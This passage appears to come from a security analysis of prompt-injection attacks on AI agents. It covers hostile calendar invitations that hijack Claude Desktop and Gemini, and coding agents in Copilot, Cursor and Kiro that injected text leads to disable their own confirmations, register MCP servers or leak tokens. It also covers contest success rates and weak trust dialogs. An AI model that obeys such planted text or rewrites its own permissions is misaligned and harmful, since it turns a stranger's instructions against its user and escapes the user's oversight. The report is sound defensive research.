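Anthropic declined to change the product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company told LayerX that the finding "falls outside our current threat model". It described Claude Desktop's MCP support as a local development tool and said that users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson said that the attack requires a user to have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts." Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

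Anthropic told Security Boulevard, in *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. Its spokesperson Jennifer Martinez acknowledged to CSO Online, in *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), that prompt injection affects all language models, and said that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were working on it.

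LayerX sees no legitimate reason for calendar data to reach a program that executes commands unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. It advises against using MCP connectors on any system where security matters. Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, told CSO Online that a proper fix would take Anthropic weeks and require a full redesign.

Paz also compared Claude's extensions with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. He said those products ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction, whereas Claude may pass data between tools without asking. His colleague Eyal Arazi attributed the difference to the fact that most competing agents run inside a browser, so an attacker who takes one over can't reach the file system or run programs on the operating system. If Arazi is right, the comparison mainly shows the value of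 that isolation, not how well the other models would handle a hostile calendar event.

The two companies disagree about one fact. LayerX describes an attack in which Claude Desktop asks for no confirmation, while Anthropic says the user must have allowed the tools to run without prompts. *PromptFiction*, Oasis Security's report on a different flaw in Claude Desktop, supports Anthropic's general point by noting that the user may have to approve each write to a file, depending on the configuration. Without the settings from LayerX's test, it is unclear how much the user had already authorized. If she had given Desktop Commander standing permission, LayerX's account is accurate about the lack of a prompt but omits a decision the attack depended on.

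Even so, a user who allows commands to run without a prompt has not obviously agreed to run commands from a stranger's calendar invitation. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures which layer, though he did not assign the layers himself in those remarks. The term comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures the data center and the customer secures what it runs there. Paz also complained that AI tools need deep access to be useful, yet their vendors don't consider themselves responsible when that access leads to harm.

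Outside commentators in CSO Online disagreed about how much responsibility Anthropic bore. Roy Ben Alta, who heads the AI vendor Oakie.ai, argued that agents exist to chain actions together and that companies should control how they deploy them, although he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, said that without a common standard, any one vendor could produce only a bespoke solution. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC blamed a young software company expanding into an area it didn't understand, and rejected the idea that autonomous agents made the problem unavoidable. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code and then shipped desktop extensions without it.

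Lambros's objection is a good one, but a sandbox strict enough to stop every harmful command would also stop much of the work that people install Desktop Commander to do. Limiting which files and network addresses it can reach would at least reduce the damage. Lambros also criticized the lack of a confirmation step between the data source and the executor. Adding one would address the flow between them directly.

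Anthropic is right that the attack depends on choices the user made, but its own announcement makes its reply less convincing. The announcement presented extensions as a way to bring MCP servers to everyone, "not just developers", and promised a directory that users could browse without "vetting code". People who accept that offer are poorly prepared to exercise the caution that Anthropic now recommends. They also have no direct way to set a rule that calendar text must never lead to a command. The administrator controls described in Anthropic's announcement and help page don't provide one either, since they allow or block whole extensions. Anthropic is best placed to add a check between the event's text and the later command, because the harness handles both.

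### Testing "zero-click" and the score of 10.0

Security researchers usually call an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to do anything, as when processing an incoming message compromises a phone. LayerX uses the label and states that its attack needs no user interaction, but its own account begins with the user's request to Claude. "No suspicious click" would be a fairer description, because the victim makes a routine work request and never has to open a suspicious file or follow a link.

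The distinction affects the severity score. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he assigned the 10.0 himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. TechRadar noted that LayerX gave no CVE, so there is no public CVE record where others could have published competing ratings.

Version 3.1 has the same base weights as 3.0. To reach 10.0, an analyst must decide both that no user interaction is required and that the scope changes. When it does, the formula is:

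B = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

impact = 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10

A program running with a user's privileges can read, alter or disable almost everything the user has, so all three damage ratings are high. Each has a weight of 0.56, which gives an impact of 6.05. Exploitability is 3.89 because the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and requires no privileges or user interaction. The formula combines these two values into a score of 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

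If the analyst counts the user's request as interaction, the user interaction weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 9.6. If the analyst also rates attack complexity as high, the complexity weight falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score falls to 8.3. Rating the scope as unchanged lowers every score.

| User interaction | Attack complexity | Score if scope changes | Score if scope is unchanged |
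|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Required | Low | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Required | High | 8.3 | 7.5 |

User interaction is the easiest of these choices because the attack can't begin until the user asks Claude to do something. Complexity is harder to rate because the attacker can't control whether the victim has both connectors, whether she has turned off permission prompts, or how the model will respond. But under the version 3.1 specification, analysts should assume that the product is already configured the way the attack requires, so the installed connectors and permissions shouldn't raise the complexity. The only remaining argument for a high rating is that the model's response is unpredictable, but LayerX says the attack is reliable.

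In CVSS 3.1, scope changes when a flaw affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's security authority. LayerX's main complaint is that extensions run without a sandbox and with the user's own access. If so, the attacker's program doesn't escape from a confined component into a more privileged one, and the scope is unchanged. The most defensible score is therefore 8.8, which is still rated high and matches the score GitLab lists for the Claude Code flaw that started MCP servers before the user could answer.

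Geordie scored the flaw 7.7 under CVSS 4.0, which has a separate metric for conditions that must exist on the target system. Geordie counted the required combination of extensions under that metric and rated the user's part as passive interaction. The score is high on the CVSS scale, but Geordie called the overall risk medium after combining it with a lower rating from a system designed for AI agents.

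LayerX counts 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users but doesn't explain how it arrived at either number. Michael Bell of Suzu Labs observed in Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* (2026) that one extension is rarely enough for the attack, which depends on a specific combination. The number of users who had connected a calendar, installed a tool that runs commands and switched off its prompts may be much smaller than 10,000. It could also be larger if LayerX counted only some of the extensions people use.

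### The same kind of invitation in Google's Gemini

Three weeks before LayerX's report, the application security company Miggo described an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that also began with a calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) covered it on January 19. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events to answer questions about her schedule.

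Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes how Miggo's researchers sent a user a calendar invitation whose description contained instructions for Gemini. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether she was free on Saturday. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the malicious one, and followed the instructions. It summarized the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It told the user only that the time slot was free. In many companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

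Gemini leaked private data to an outsider using only its ordinary ability to create calendar events, without running any program on the user's computer. Removing tools like Desktop Commander would therefore prevent the worst result in LayerX's demonstration but not this leak, because data can escape through any tool that can write where an outsider can read.

The user's request also matters less in Miggo's attack than in LayerX's. In LayerX's attack, the user asked Claude to take action on her events without saying which action, so what she wanted was at least somewhat ambiguous. The user in Miggo's attack asked Gemini a yes-or-no question. Nothing in her request called for copying the day's meetings anywhere, which makes this a clearer case of prompt injection.

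Miggo argues that filters looking for suspicious strings would struggle with such text, because each instruction resembles something a user might legitimately ask. The same request to summarize Tuesday's meetings is harmless from the calendar's owner but harmful from a stranger. Miggo therefore recommends controls that track where data came from and whose intention an action serves. The harness in LayerX's case would have needed the same information.

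Google confirmed Miggo's finding and fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Anthropic refused to treat LayerX's finding as a flaw, even though running a program can do far more damage than leaking a schedule. The companies may have responded differently partly because of who supplied the software. Google makes the calendar, the assistant and the tool that connects them, so it had nobody else to hold responsible. In LayerX's case, the user had added a third-party program to Claude Desktop, and Anthropic could point to that decision.

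### Permissions and isolation since February

Anthropic does not appear to have isolated desktop extensions since LayerX's report. In July 2026 its documentation still recommended them to developers who need direct access to files or control of desktop applications, and did not describe a sandbox. The original announcement already mentioned the screen for reviewing permissions, so that protection is not new. It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed the default permissions in individual releases of Claude Desktop.

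Anthropic now recommends remote MCP servers for its directory and calls the desktop format the secondary way to distribute a server. A remote server can't start a program on the user's computer by itself, so this preference could reduce the number of extensions with local access. The extensions that remain can still receive text from outsiders, including through a remote connector.

Anthropic also requires developers who submit a server to the directory to annotate every tool. The Model Context Protocol defines annotations for whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it interacts with the outside world. A harness could use these annotations to require approval when a destructive tool follows one that has read outside content. But the tool's developer writes the annotations, so a harness cannot rely on them without some check of its own.

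Desktop Commander was still in the directory on October 1, 2026, with its tool for starting processes. Its page warns users to choose only connectors from developers they trust, because Anthropic cannot verify that the tools will work as intended or that they won't change. But the help page describes the directory's tools as "Anthropic-reviewed".

Anthropic fixed the flaw Oasis Security found, which let a link open Claude Desktop and submit an attacker's prompt without the user reviewing it. Since version 1.1.2321, the user has to send the prompt herself. Oasis Security's report also shows a limit of confirmation prompts for extensions. To avoid a suspicious file request, the researchers had Claude wait until the user asked for some code, then add the attacker's lines to the file. Any confirmation prompt would then concern a file she had just asked Claude to write.

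## Instructions hidden in the text an agent reads

The calendar attack needed two connectors that the user had installed separately. An AI-powered editor has the equivalent of both built in, because it reads text written by strangers and has many features that start programs or open web addresses. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in such editors. The name plays on IDE (integrated development environment), an editor with built-in tools for running and testing code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Marzouk found the flaws over six months in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and Cline, and that 24 of the flaws have CVE identifiers. He was most surprised that several of his attack chains worked against every product he tested.

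### Three links from a sentence to a command

Marzouk's attack chains have three steps. First, text from an outsider steers the model. The model then calls a tool that the harness lets it use without asking for approval, such as one that reads or writes files. Finally, an ordinary editor feature, often older than the agent, acts on what the tool did. The tool and the feature may both work as their developers intended.

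The last link helps explain why the same chains worked so widely. The podcast Resilient Cyber, which interviewed Marzouk (now at Microsoft), traces the flaws to the base layer these editors share. Cursor and Kiro are built on Visual Studio Code, and Copilot runs inside it, so all three have its features. The total of 30 therefore probably counts some mechanisms once for each product that inherited them.

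A flaw in Kiro, the editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), let hidden instructions lead to code execution. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber describe it in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, written for Cymulate, a company that sells security testing. The attacker hides an instruction in something Kiro is likely to read, such as a README or a documentation page. When the developer asks a question that brings this text into the context, the model calls Kiro's file-writing tool and creates a task file in the project. Kiro didn't ask the developer for approval before writing files inside the project.

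Nothing runs at that point. But Kiro inherited tasks from Visual Studio Code, and a task can be set to run whenever someone opens the folder. The next time the developer opens the project, the attacker's command runs with her privileges. If she commits the new file, the command can also run with her colleagues' privileges when they open the project.

The developer has to make an ordinary request first, as in the calendar attack, and here she also has to reopen the folder, although the researchers call this attack "zero-click".

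Data can leak through a similar chain without any program running. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a test in which one of its researchers planted instructions in a public issue and asked Copilot's agent mode about it. The model used the file-reading tool, which needed no approval, to open the file where Copilot stores the user's GitHub token, a secret that gives access to the user's account. It then used Simple Browser, a preview window meant for testing websites on the developer's own machine, to open an address on the researcher's server with the token attached to the end.

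Opening the address was enough to deliver the token, because a web server receives the full address of every page a visitor requests. Visual Studio Code isolated the page inside the preview window, which protects the editor from the page but doesn't stop the request from sending the token. GitHub changed Simple Browser to require the user's confirmation before it opens a new address.

The same researcher had found an earlier leak through the tool for fetching web pages. That tool skipped its confirmation for a list of trusted sites, but it looked for a trusted name anywhere in the address instead of checking which site the address led to, so an attacker could get past it by putting a trusted name in the path of his own site. This was an ordinary programming error that a better check fixes. The preview window, by contrast, lacked a confirmation because its developers had expected it to show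 local pages.

### Features built for a person at the keyboard

Automatic reloading is useful to a developer who edits a settings file by hand. She has just typed the change, so she presumably wants the editor to apply it. When an agent can write to the same file, a saved change is no longer evidence that the user wanted it, but the editor still applies it.

Agents also undermine the trust dialog, which appears once, when the developer opens a project. Kalendarov and colleagues point out that after the developer had trusted a folder, Kiro gave no further alert when the folder's editor settings changed, even if the agent changed them in response to a stranger's text. Even a developer who inspected every file before trusting the folder could not have caught the dangerous one, because it did not exist yet.

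Reviewing an edit after it is saved is a weak safeguard for settings files, which can take effect before the user reviews them. Copilot shows each edit and lets the user keep or undo it, but GitHub explains that the change is already on disk by then, so choosing "keep" does nothing. Saving first lets the agent work through several files in sequence, and it suits source code because a bad line usually does no harm until someone runs the program.

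Vendors could remove much of this danger by asking the user before every write. GitHub says that asking about every use of a tool would be tedious, so some standard tools run automatically. The flaws arise because vendors treat reading and editing files as safe but running commands as unsafe, even though editing certain files amounts to running a command.

### Agents that rewrote their own permissions

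The most striking cases involve files that control the agent itself. An agent that can write to its own settings can turn off its approval prompts or give itself a new tool.

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found that injected text could make GitHub Copilot turn off all its confirmations. According to his post *GitHub Copilot*, the text got the model to add an experimental Visual Studio Code setting to the project's settings file. The setting took effect immediately, and the model then ran a terminal command that would normally have needed approval. Rehberger used this to open the Calculator on Windows and macOS, and also showed that the hijacked agent could install remote-control software.

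He reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in August as CVE-2025-53773. GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the first safe release. At least two other people, Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, had independently found the same flaw. GitHub's own researcher had achieved code execution by a related method, in which the agent changed the command that starts an MCP server and the editor restarted the server before he could review the edit. Since several people found the same weakness in one product within a few months, attackers could probably have found it too.

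GitHub reports that the agent can no longer edit files outside the project and that changes to sensitive files, such as settings, require confirmation. The first round of fixes was incomplete. In a November 2025 post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzouk announced that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released another, CVE-2025-64660.

Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, demonstrated for Aim Labs that a message in a public Slack channel could get Cursor's agent to give itself a new tool. The developer had connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server. When she asked about the channel, the attacker's message led the model to "improve" Cursor's list of MCP servers, and Cursor started each new server as soon as its entry appeared in the file. Abu writes that the new server's command ran even if the user rejected the edit.

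The official record of this flaw, CVE-2025-54135, gives a somewhat different cause. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing MCP configuration file but not before creating one, so projects without the file were more exposed. Abu instead describes an approval that came too late. Both accounts may be accurate, since Abu's example uses the file in the developer's home directory and the record refers to the one inside the project. Abu says Cursor merged a patch one day after his July 7 report and shipped it in version 1.3, while the record lists the version as 1.3.9.

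AWS's Kiro was vulnerable to hidden instructions three times in about seven months. Rehberger tested it on July 15, 2025, the day of its release. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two attacks. Hidden instructions could make the agent add every command to the list that Kiro runs without asking, or register a new MCP server, which started when the configuration file was saved. AWS fixed both by August 5, in version 0.1.42, and issued no CVE.

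In February 2026, two teams reported new versions of the flaw to AWS within ten days of each other. The first was Cymulate's finding about tasks. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the second, which again added an MCP server, this time through the list in the user's home directory. Fishbein hid the instructions in white, one-pixel text on a page that looked like ordinary documentation. After the developer approved fetching the page, Kiro wrote the file and started the server. Kiro sometimes showed a warning about the changed configuration, but it loaded the new server whatever the user answered.

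Fishbein argues that a request to summarize documentation would be enough to start the attack. In her demonstration, the developer made the attack easier by telling Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions". Obeying setup instructions is partly defensible after such a request, although the developer couldn't see the instructions she was endorsing. Neither request would justify Kiro changing its list of servers without asking.

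| Product and finder | What the agent changed | Reported | Fixed | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (Rehberger and others) | The setting that turns off all confirmations | June 29, 2025 | August 2025; a second fix by November | CVE-2025-53773, then CVE-2025-64660 |
| Cursor (Abu) | The list of MCP servers | July 7, 2025 | Version 1.3 or 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-54135 |
| Kiro (Rehberger) | The list of pre-approved commands, or the project's MCP servers | July 15, 2025 | Version 0.1.42 | None |
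| Kiro (Kalendarov and colleagues) | The project's automatic tasks | February 2, 2026 | Version 0.11 | CVE-2026-10591 |
| Kiro (Fishbein) | The MCP servers in the home directory | February 11, 2026 | By April 3, 2026; confirmed in version 0.11.130 | None |

AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published on June 2, names only the tasks flaw but describes the defect broadly, as too few restrictions on writing to "execution-sensitive paths". Kiro now asks before it changes such files. Both teams tested versions released after AWS had fixed Rehberger's two routes, so that fix did not cover every file that could be exploited in the same way. Rehberger had advised AWS to require approval for all writes and to move the list of approved commands from the project to the user's profile. Moving the list would not have been enough by itself, because Kiro could also write to the user's home directory, where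 the server list in Fishbein's attack was already stored.

AWS has also played down the danger of such text. Its notice *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) responds to Rehberger's posts by noting that the problems require an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. That is true, but these conditions rule out few attacks, because developers open chat sessions to have the agent read files and can't know which files are malicious until someone has read them.

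### Severity scores and the lack of known attacks

The severity scores for these flaws vary more than the flaws themselves. Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 7.8, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), because it treated the attack as local and requiring user interaction. MITRE's record lists the Cursor flaw at 8.6, with a network attack, high complexity and no user interaction, although the scoring formula gives 8.5 for the ratings in that record. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31649 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) lists the same flaw at 9.8, with low complexity and no privileges needed. Kalendarov and colleagues score the Kiro flaw 8.8.

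In every case, a stranger's text gets an agent to change a file that the editor then acts on, so the gaps mostly reflect the analysts' choices, as with the calendar attack.

None of the records shows that criminals have used the flaws. Microsoft listed the Copilot flaw as not exploited and rated exploitation as less likely. CISA's assessments of the Cursor and Kiro flaws also list no exploitation (GCVE, 2026, reproduces the Kiro assessment). CISA judged that neither of these two attacks could be automated, but it had judged that the leak of Claude Code's API key, which involved no model, could be.

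### Where the chain can be cut

Most of the fixes make the harness require approval before the agent writes to certain files. This applies an old control, file permissions, to the agent. Visual Studio Code didn't need this check before, because only the user or a program she had installed wrote to files from inside the editor.

Changing the editor's defaults can cut the third link too. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) quotes a member of the Visual Studio Code team who said in early 2026 that version 1.109 would change the default for tasks. He also warned that tasks are not the only risk in a trusted project. A changed default helps against hostile repositories as well as hijacked agents, but each feature that acts on a file needs its own change.

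A list of protected files also fails if the dangerous file isn't a settings file. Kalendarov and colleagues found such a case in the command-line version of Cursor on Windows. Its file-writing tool could turn encoded text into a working program without asking the user, who saw only the text. If the agent gave that program the name of a standard developer tool, Cursor ran it by mistake at the next prompt after a restart, because Windows looks for programs in the current folder first. Cursor closed the report after eight days, saying that findings that require a malicious program "lack an attack vector." That reply doesn't address the finding that the agent itself can create the program. The researchers still listed the product as vulnerable in June 2026.

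The researchers found the same current-folder mistake in GitHub's command-line Copilot, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop application, all of which could run a fake copy of Git from the project. These three attacks work even with the model disconnected, provided the attacker delivers the program inside the repository, so they belong with the harness flaws in project settings. Using an absolute path to the real Git would fix all three flaws. Cursor could block the last step of its attack chain by doing the same for the tool it looks up.

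The remaining link is the first one, the model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text. If models almost never did this, the other two links would matter much less.

### How often models follow the hidden text

The people who find these flaws seldom measure how often the attacks succeed. Fishbein says hers worked within one or two attempts. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, which describes instructions hidden in a file's name, says only that the method did not work every time. Rehberger got Copilot to follow instructions written in invisible characters on several occasions, but he calls that version unreliable and says models commonly refuse it. GitHub's researcher noticed that models often ignored an injected instruction until he changed the wording, for example by attaching a condition that was true or by imitating Copilot's own system prompt. He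 thought Claude Sonnet 4 was the best trained of the models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) systematically tested two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put attack instructions in rules files, which contain instructions for how an agent should write code for a project and which developers often copy from public collections. The researchers matched each of a set of real rules files with a popular open-source project and inserted one of 314 attack instructions. These came from a public library of commands that security teams use to imitate attackers, and covered 70 known techniques, from listing a machine's settings to stealing credentials. The researchers removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions and presented each command as a debugging step to complete before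 any other work.

The editors ran the attackers' commands in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the product and model. These figures are higher because the researchers turned on automatic execution, so commands ran without approval, and put the instructions in a rules file, which the editors are meant to follow. On the other hand, the attacks all used one plain template, which the researchers did not try to improve after a failure. The result is good evidence about imported rules files in an editor that runs commands without approval, but weaker evidence about instructions in a web page comment.

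A public contest organized by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, produced much lower rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models released in 2025. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, and the rest involved agents that used business tools or operated a screen. In the coding scenarios, the attacker's text appeared in places such as code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. In one type of coding scenario, the attacker's goal was to make an agent that had been asked to fix a bug insert a backdoor instead.

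An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final message also had to hide what had happened. All 13 models failed at least sometimes. Across all three kinds of agent combined, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were generally only slightly more resistant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable but easy to mislead.

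Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to target. A real attacker has to guess both. But the scoring tends to understate vulnerability, because an agent that installs a backdoor and then tells the user counts as having resisted the attack. By the time the user reads the message, a command may already have done its damage.

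The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a text, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts. The 3.2% includes everything people tried while still learning, while the 12.8% is closer to the success rate of an attacker who discards what visibly fails.

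*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on an earlier and larger contest that compared text reaching the agent indirectly with text the attacker types to it as a user.

| Study | What it tested | Attempts or attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and Copilot, commands running automatically | 314 instructions in rules files | 41% to 84% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models as coding, tool-using and screen-operating agents | 271,588 attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt |
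| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | 22 models as agents with policies to follow | About 1.8 million attempts | 27.1% indirect, 5.7% direct |

The gap between indirect and direct attacks in the last row is the most useful part of that study because it suggests that models were better at refusing a hostile user than at ignoring a hostile document. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7% for both kinds of attack together, but its contest recorded just over 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The averages must therefore use a different denominator or weighting, so they can't be compared directly with the per-attempt rates from the later contest.

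All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors train new models to resist the attacks collected in such contests. Gray Swan shares the data with the companies whose models it tested, several of which also sponsored the contest and contributed authors to the paper. Current models may well do better against the same texts, but it is harder to say how they would do against texts written specifically for them.

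### Attackers who adapt

A defense can stop every attack in a fixed test set and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Dziemian and colleagues write that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defenses for which earlier tests had reported a 0% attack success rate. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews the literature on coding assistants and catalogs 42 attack techniques. Most of the 18 defenses it examines stopped fewer than half of the attacks from a sophisticated attacker who adapted to them. These figures come from separate studies with different tests, so they are only a rough indication and can't be used to rank the defenses.

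*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on this problem, in which competitors attacked 10 models and five defenses in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. To win, a competitor had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish the user's. This requirement makes the contest more realistic than a test that checks only for the harmful action, because a user would notice if the agent abandoned their task.

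### What a rate of 1% means over many attempts

A model that follows injected text once in a hundred attempts sounds fairly safe. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows the results for p at 1% and at the lowest and highest rates from Gray Swan's contest.

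| Rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 58.9% | More than 99.9% |

An attacker can make a hundred attempts with little effort, either by planting text in a hundred pages or packages or by publishing one page that a hundred agents will read. The developer does not see the failed attempts, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction normally continues its work.

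The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false for prompt injection. Suppose the 1% is an average over a hundred different texts, one of which always works while the others never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and uses it a hundred times against the same agent has a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% the formula gives. An attacker who uses each text once is certain to succeed.

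Coding agents may be closer to this extreme than to independent draws. GitHub notes that Visual Studio Code sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model then responds more consistently to the same input, so a text that has failed or worked once will tend to do so again. Differences in the surrounding files and the user's request restore some variation.

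This consistency favors an attacker who prepares. He can install the same editor, test wordings in private and publish only the one that works, as GitHub's researcher did in effect. The contest average, which includes beginners' failures, is then a poor guide to whether his first public attempt will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that some strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models, so the attacker may not need to know which model his victim uses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* measured repeated attempts on a subset of its attacks, and the success rate against most models reached nearly 100% within 10 queries. Under the formula, each attempt would need a 37% chance of success to reach 99% in 10 attempts.

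Shared causes can also work against the attacker. If a thousand developers use the same editor and model, a text with an average success rate of 1% might compromise ten of them, nearly all of them, or none, depending on whether it works on that version. One update can then end the attack for everyone. The formula leaves out such setbacks, as well as the chance that someone notices the text after the first few attempts and takes it down.

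The rates describe only the model, and the harness must still allow the resulting action. A rule that blocks the agent from writing to the tasks file gives the same result on every attempt, which no model is guaranteed to do. Kiro and Cursor now ask the user for approval instead, so the result depends on what the user understands from the approval prompt.

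## What trust dialogs and approval prompts tell the user

Someone who opens a cloned project in a coding agent usually has to press Enter once, to accept a trust dialog, before she can type a request. In Utevsky's TrustFall tests, published in May 2026, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI all started the project's MCP servers as soon as he accepted the dialog, before the model had produced anything. An MCP server can be any program the project's author chooses, so a hostile author could take over the user's machine once she presses Enter.

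### Four dialogs for the same decision

The four programs do the same thing once the user accepts, but their dialogs tell her different amounts about it.

| Program | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, but the attacker chooses the names in its list. Utevsky called his test server "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code for mistakes. The configuration file can also hold the server's entire program on one line, so a developer who searches the folder for a suspicious script before answering won't find one. Showing the command behind each name would help, but only for people who can understand it.

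Utevsky reports a reply only from Anthropic. He found the same behavior in all four products and concluded that it was an industry convention, which researchers cannot disclose to a vendor as they would a vulnerability.

### What Claude Code's dialog stopped mentioning

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's MCP configuration could run code. The user could trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The new dialog asks, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It no longer includes the MCP warning or the option to trust the folder with its servers off.

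Utevsky objects to the word "here". The server's files may be in the folder, but the running program can access everything the user's account can. A user could easily take "here" as a limit on what the program can access.

Accepting the dialog activates the project's hooks and most of its environment variables as well as its MCP servers. A warning about MCP servers alone would leave out the first two. The new, more general question covers all three, but it is too vague to tell the user about any of them.

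Claude Code is also supposed to show a separate prompt before it enables a project's MCP servers. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *How we approach security* stated that new MCP servers require trust verification, and Anthropic's current security page says that a project's servers have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip. In March 2026, Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.69 listed a fix for a trust dialog that had silently enabled every server in the project, so that users would now see "the per-server approval dialog as expected".

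TrustFall avoids that second prompt because the hostile repository's settings approve the server in advance. Anthropic treated it as a bug when accepting the trust dialog accidentally enabled every server, but as intended behavior when the repository's settings had the same effect in version 2.1.129. Anthropic can argue that the user accepted those settings when she trusted the folder, but that argument depends on how much the trust dialog told her.

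### A stronger warning for the other setting

A project's settings can also specify bypassPermissions, the mode without approval prompts. When Utevsky set this mode in a project file, a separate warning in red text with "No, exit" preselected appeared after the trust dialog. The settings that approve MCP servers produced no such warning.

He considers this backwards. An approved server starts immediately and runs the attacker's program whatever the model does, while in bypass mode nothing happens until the model requests an action, and the model may decline to do anything harmful.

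According to Utevsky, Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces. The red warning is an extra layer of defense on one, so its absence on the other doesn't mean a boundary is missing. Bypass mode removes the approval prompts that normally restrain the model, while the server settings belong to the project's configuration, for which Anthropic considers the trust dialog sufficient. This may explain the difference, but it doesn't help a user judge the risk from the warnings she sees.

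Utevsky goes too far, however, when he calls the server settings strictly more dangerous, because which setting is worse depends on who is attacking. If the repository's author is hostile, the server settings are worse because an attack through them works every time. If the author is honest but careless, his server is probably harmless, while bypass mode leaves the session open to anyone whose text the agent later reads, such as the author of a web page. Both settings justify a clear warning.

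An administrator can configure every machine in a company to stop projects from approving their own servers, but few seem to do so. The evidence for this is one vendor's impression rather than a survey. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he had seldom seen such a configuration.

### An edit that landed on another file

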